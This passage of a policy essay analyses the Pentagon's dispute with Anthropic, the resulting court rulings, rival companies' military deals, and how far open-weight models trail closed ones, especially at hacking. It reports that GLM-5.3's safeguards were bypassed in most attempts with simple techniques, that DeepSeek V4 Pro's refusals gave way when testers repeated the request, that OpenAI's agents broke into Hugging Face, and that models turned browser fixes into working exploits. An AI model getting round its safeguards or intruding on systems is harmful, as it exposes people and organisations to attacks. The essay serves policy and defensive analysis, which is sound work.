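Hegseth wanted more than priority, and Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that whether the law allowed this depended on what exactly the government demanded. He also argued that the law's ambiguities could help either side. Making Anthropic deliver the existing Claude under different terms would be a smaller step than making its engineers train a new Claude that refused less. The law firm Jones Walker called the threat probably the most expansive attempt at AI regulation in US history.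 Lawfare reported that the administration never carried it out, so no court has decided whether the Act goes that far.

On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump chose a different punishment and ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to replace it. Hegseth then announced that no company that did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

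This second order was the greater threat to the company. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $25 million a quarter, about half a percent of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft also work for the military, and they supply Anthropic's computing power and bring in almost half its revenue. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers later took a much narrower position, telling the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Defense Department.

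### Two courts, two answers

The department had used two procurement laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Result | Anthropic won most of its claims | The Pentagon won, 2–1 |
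| Main reasoning | Officials retaliated against criticism and gave Anthropic no chance to respond first | Officials reasonably feared that Anthropic would make Claude refuse authorised tasks |

The law in the California case defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or tamper with a national security system. Judge Rita Lin found nothing to suggest that Anthropic would do this. The company could not see the military's requests, or alter or switch off a model after delivery. The government's behaviour also made the danger hard to believe. On 4 March, after Hegseth had formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, the official responsible for the negotiations wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here". Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but not that it could punish Anthropic for its opinions.

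The appeals court majority, ruling on the other law, said the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic can't change a model that the military is already running, but it can train the next one to refuse more. The military can test each new version before using it, however, and keep the old one if it prefers it.

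Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her reading seems better suited to a law about hidden danger, because Anthropic had told the Pentagon exactly what it objected to. Under the majority's reading, any developer whose model refuses a lawful military request could also be designated a supply chain risk.

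The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but doesn't ban Claude from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing. It argued that the judges had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

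### What OpenAI and the other companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. It accepted "all lawful purposes", the kind of wording Anthropic had refused. But it also said its technology must not carry out mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons or make high-stakes automated decisions, such as those in a social credit system. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* adds that its models will run only in the cloud, behind filters that the company operates and can update.

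The Decoder points out that "all lawful" can be interpreted broadly. If officials consider a surveillance programme lawful but OpenAI considers it mass surveillance, the company has to decide whether to block its own customer. In November, Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that OpenAI still described all three bans as part of its contracts and supported legislation on the riskiest military uses.

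OpenAI may have more practical control than Anthropic had, because its filters can stop a request, while Anthropic had delivered a model it couldn't monitor and relied on the contract. This makes it harder to explain the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic solely by a fear of outside interference. However, Amodei told his employees that the protections in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater".

On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and the start-up Reflection, and added Oracle a few hours later. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), the agreements cover networks that handle secret and more sensitive information. Some companies had not yet finished their contracts, and the Pentagon didn't publish any prices. The Pentagon said the original seven had accepted "any lawful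 use", according to a New York Times report carried by the Miami Herald.

### The power of a large customer

A government that buys AI can use it in ways the public can't. Claude Gov's terms allowed offensive hacking, and in September officials described early use of frontier models tuned for the military. The company earns money from these sales, and the state gains abilities it would otherwise have to build itself. If the contracts stay secret, the public may not find out what those abilities are.

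A company that depends on such contracts, or hopes for more of them, also has a reason to agree to the government's other requests. The administration that buys OpenAI's models also asked it to delay GPT-5.6, though there is no public evidence that the military agreement affected OpenAI's answer. Anthropic could afford to lose its Pentagon contract, but a smaller developer that earned half its revenue from the military probably couldn't.

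The government needs its suppliers too. Claude was at first the only AI model available on classified networks. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days from 5 March, until 1 September, to remove it. Ten days after that deadline, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon was still moving classified work to other models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, concluded that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". With eight suppliers, the Pentagon can replace any one more easily, so each has less power to insist on limits.

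Officials still wanted Anthropic's best hacking model. The National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos Preview by May, despite the president's ban. On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that vetted US public-sector security teams could get Mythos 5.2 through Amazon's government cloud. One analyst at the contractor Booz Allen had used Mythos Preview to review eight working systems in 12 days, which previously took a larger team months. Wanting this kind of help gives a government a reason not to destroy the company that provides it.

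Courts can also check the government, but slowly. The appeals court refused in April to suspend the Pentagon's designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges didn't want to manage the military's AI supply during an active conflict.

Employees and customers can also resist. OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief in support of Anthropic, their employers' competitor. Users angry about OpenAI's deal pushed the Claude app above ChatGPT in Apple's App Store.

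A government could seize a model's weights, but the model could fall behind within months, and the government would need skilled researchers to build the next one. Aschenbrenner puts the core team for a national project at a few hundred people, so losing even a few dozen could hurt it badly. That gives researchers bargaining power as long as they are free to resign. But those who object to military work have fewer places to go now that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX have reached agreements with the Pentagon.

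## Do open-weight models defeat attempts to hold AI back?

When a developer withholds a model, people who want it can wait until another company publishes the weights of one about as good. If that takes four months, the developer has delayed access to that level of capability by four months. The same is true when a government delays a release. How much this weakens the case for holding models back depends on how far open-weight models are behind closed ones, and on what people do with the extra time.

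### How large the gap is

By the newest estimate, the best open-weight models are about three months behind the best closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, which scored 337. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

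Raschka measures how long ago the public could first use a closed model that matched an open-weight model's score. This gap therefore grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. Kimi's gap was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November.

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, uses a method from school exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

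1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then converts them to a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 about 12 times the odds. If DeepSeek's model solves a task one time in five, GPT-5.5 should solve it about three times in four.

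Other estimates cover only hacking. They include *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI. Epoch AI has also calculated an overall average.

| Estimate (2026) | Open-weight model | Abilities tested | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Overall | 3 months |
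| Epoch AI, May | Average of the leaders since January | Overall | 4 months |
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, including hacking | 8 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

AISI had measured a gap of 6–10 months for most of 2025, so open-weight models seem to have been catching up at hacking. Barry's later figure doesn't continue the trend, but the two groups used different tests.

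### Why an average can mislead

The choice of tests can change the estimated lag by half a year. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked about two months behind, while CAISI found a lag of eight months on its own tests. The model scored 90% on a well-known set of science questions, close to GPT-5.5's 96%. On an unpublished test of translating programs between programming languages, it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. CAISI's figure is more credible because it committed to its tests before it saw the results.

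*How far behind are open models*, a forum post, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private tests may overstate it, because testers often use Chinese models through outside hosting companies that may run them badly. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue against using one set of benchmarks for every period. Once the leading models score close to 100% on a test, other models can catch up on it while falling further behind on harder tasks.

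An overall average is also a poor guide to any one dangerous ability. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the vulnerabilities, on average. A month later, the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find vulnerabilities. GLM-5.3 beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on one benchmark, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On Barry's index, which combines more tests, GLM-5.3 is still at least six months behind.

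The most relevant case of a withheld model is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April but did not release to the public. In September, Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that similarly capable models had arrived. Barry's estimate of a six- or seven-month lag suggests that this was a little early, since Mythos Preview had not been announced that long before GLM-5.3's release. But GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits by itself, which is the ability Anthropic was worried about, so an attacker may not need the best model.

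### Why companies give their weights away

A developer can profit from weights it gives away. Chip and cloud companies earn money when other people run models. Nvidia, which sells chips, released open-weight models for businesses in October, as did the start-up Reflection, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*. Amazon can earn money by renting computing power to customers who run Ergo.

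A company short of chips can also reach customers it couldn't serve itself by publishing its model's weights. Inc. Russia reports that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was world class but doubted that the company had enough advanced computing power for large customers. With the weights published, others can run the model on their own machines, and programmers get used to it.

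Releasing a model's weights for free can also hurt a rival. Any company with enough chips can sell access to an open-weight model, so competition keeps the price close to the cost of running the model. A closed developer then has to justify charging more. Cloutier and colleagues describe a widespread fear that this will ruin frontier developers' profit margins.

A developer has less reason to publish a model's weights when people will pay to use it. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, when that model was only 71 days behind the best closed models. Epoch AI's data list Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through an API. Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models but kept the large Qwen3-Max on its own servers. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, two days before it launched GPT-5, a much stronger closed model.

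Moonshot and DeepSeek have continued to publish their models' weights. Moonshot put Kimi K3 on its own service in July, with the weights due within eleven days, and released them under its own licence. In November it published K3.1 Pro, which beat GPT-6 Astra on a financial research benchmark, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. DeepSeek published V4 Pro in the spring and cut its prices again in October.

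### Z.ai's conditions

On 14 August, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Selected security partners got access first. This was a shorter version of what Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview, but Z.ai acknowledged that it would lose control of the model once the weights were public.

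Z.ai published the model's weights on 25 August, three days early, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. The licence allows almost anyone to use, change and sell the model, but a company with more than $10 billion in revenue over twelve months must first pass a security review if it sells API access or fine-tuning to others. Z.ai decides the scope of the review. Finished products are exempt, so a cloud company of that size would need the review to sell access to GLM-5.3 but not to build it into an office assistant.

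This clause does more to protect Z.ai's business than to protect people from hackers. A large cloud company is the competitor most able to take Z.ai's API customers, but is also the kind of host most likely to monitor misuse. A criminal gang with rented chips falls below the revenue threshold and would ignore the licence anyway. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has no such clause, and by 2 September people had downloaded it more than four times as often as the full model.

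The two weeks of safety work didn't achieve much either. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of attempts with simple techniques. They work for a competitor, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open-weight models. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a task, AISI simply asked again a few times.

There is little public sign that the Chinese government is limiting such releases. Z.ai presented the delay as its own decision, and Moonshot published a stronger general model ten weeks later. US officials suspect that Beijing instead encourages companies to give models away so that other countries will depend on them. The government's approach could change if Chinese officials began to worry about attacks on their own networks, since Chinese companies run much of the same software as American ones.

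### Do delays send Americans to Chinese models?

In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support. Anysphere, which makes Cursor, built a coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. DoorDash has approved several families of Chinese models. The chairs want to ban Chinese models from government systems and federal contract work and remove them from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They also want stronger American open-weight models.

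OpenRouter is a service that passes customers' requests to many different models. In August, 60% of the tokens that Americans requested through it went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, according to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026). The figure leaves out companies that run open-weight models on their own machines. But it also leaves out customers who buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, and OpenRouter probably attracts people who shop around for low prices.

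A share of tokens is also very different from a share of spending. The report found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. If open-weight tokens cost a thirtieth as much as closed ones, 60% of tokens would account for less than 5% of spending. At a fifth of the price, they would account for 23%.

Open-weight models often save less on a finished task than their per-token prices suggest. In a test by the data company Snowflake, GLM-5.2 used about twice as many tokens as Claude Opus 4.7 and cost 48% less per session. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost between 53% less and 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model of similar ability, depending on the benchmark.

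The claim that restrictions drive customers away is harder to test. In July, the House Committee on Homeland Security worried about companies and security teams having to choose between "expensive or restricted U.S. models" and cheap Chinese ones. In one clear example, American models refused to help Hugging Face investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents, so the company used GLM-5.2. But the refusals came from safeguards on models already on sale, not from a delayed launch.

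The companies in the House report are weaker evidence for the claim. *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reports that Airbnb launched its Qwen-based agent in 2025 and Anysphere released its Kimi-based model in March 2026. Both companies had chosen their models before Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview or the government delayed anything. They and DoorDash gave performance, cost, speed and flexibility as their reasons.

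June 2026 should be a better test. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 on the 12th, and Z.ai opened GLM-5.2 to subscribers on the 13th. If many customers left because of the shutdown, weekly figures should show Chinese models gaining quickly in the second half of June and keeping those customers after Fable 5 returned in July. Even then, it would be hard to separate the effect of the shutdown from the effect of a good new model. The published 60% figure covers a single month, so it can't show a change. Anthropic's revenue grew by almost half in the following quarter, so any loss was too small to stop its growth.

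A review of a few weeks also uses up only part of an American developer's lead. Fable 5.1 had been available for 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro matched it. If officials had held Fable 5.1 back for 30 days, Anthropic would still have had 34 days without an open-weight equivalent. The delay would have had a commercial cost, but customers would have had no Chinese model of that quality to switch to during the review. The claim is more plausible for long or unpredictable delays, which give customers a reason to keep a downloaded model that nobody can switch off.

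### What three, six or twelve months can buy

Defenders had 20 weeks between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the publication of GLM-5.3's weights. Landolt and colleagues estimate that a defender with Mythos Preview takes about ten weeks to find and fix a typical flaw, and that users take about nine more to install the update.

Three months is therefore enough to write fixes for most flaws that defenders start on immediately, but not to get them onto everyone's machines. Six months is enough for both and leaves a few weeks for complications. But six months doesn't help a volunteer who has received 50 reports and can deal with only five, or a hospital whose scanner runs on software that nobody updates any more. Replacing such equipment, or disconnecting it from the internet, can easily take a year.

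Attackers also work faster once the delay ends. Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published in the source code but not yet sent to users. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the model turned them into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each, and each exploit needed only one click from the victim. Software makers would therefore do well to use part of any delay to get fixes to users sooner after writing them, because that will protect users from flaws that nobody has found yet.

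Governments can act within four months if they don't need a new law. The White House signed its executive order eight weeks after the Mythos announcement and finished its review framework less than nine weeks later. Congress needs longer; the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, had not passed by December. A year might be enough to bring an agreed law into force, but probably not to develop one from scratch. The White House framework reportedly exempts open-weight models, so it currently does nothing to lengthen the time governments have to act.

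### Can control of chips replace control of weights?

Anyone who downloads a model's weights still needs the hardware to run them. GLM-5.3 consists of 753 billion numbers. At one byte each, they take up 753 gigabytes, more than five Nvidia H200 chips can hold. A government that can't stop a download could still restrict exports of such chips or require cloud companies to check who rents them.

This works better against large operations than against small ones. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack on a company network costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A criminal can rent that much computing power with a stolen credit card. Someone who wanted to attack 100,000 companies at once would need millions of dollars and many chips, and a cloud company would be more likely to notice.

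Chip controls also weaken with time. On the day it released GLM-5.3, Z.ai supplied instructions for running it on Huawei's Ascend chips, so running the model doesn't require Nvidia chips. Volunteers soon made compressed versions that need less memory. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a home computer's graphics card matched frontier models within a year of their release. Controls on large chips may therefore delay ordinary attackers by some additional months, and they limit how many copies of a model a hostile state can run, but they don't keep an ability rare for long.

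### Openness as a check on power

If no company published its weights, a few developers and the governments that regulate them would decide who could use advanced AI. Open-weight models limit that power. A hospital can keep using a downloaded model after a supplier raises its prices or a foreign government orders a shutdown. Researchers can also study the weights directly, and AISI uses open-weight models for some of its safety research. In Gan's race model, developers slow down when none can keep a lead, which is another reason for openness.

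Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that defences built with open models can stop millions of attacks. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic named Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Papadatos seems right about the first months after a release, when attackers can use the new model immediately but most organisations haven't installed the fixes. Delangue's argument is stronger in the long run, especially for small organisations that will never be on a list of trusted partners.

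Open weights are also an incomplete check on power, because they do more to prevent a monopoly on the technology than on its large-scale use. An open-weight model that is three months old lets the public see roughly what the leading companies can do, and use much of it. But a company with a million chips can run far more copies of its newest model than a university can run of an older one.

A developer could preserve this benefit without publishing every model immediately. It could publish a model's weights six months after the model went on sale, which would give defenders time to install fixes and outside testers time to look for dangers that no update can remove. The public would still get a model that nobody could take away. The delay would only work as a safety measure if the other leading developers waited too, but Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, then the best downloadable model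 at hacking, only eleven days after announcing it.
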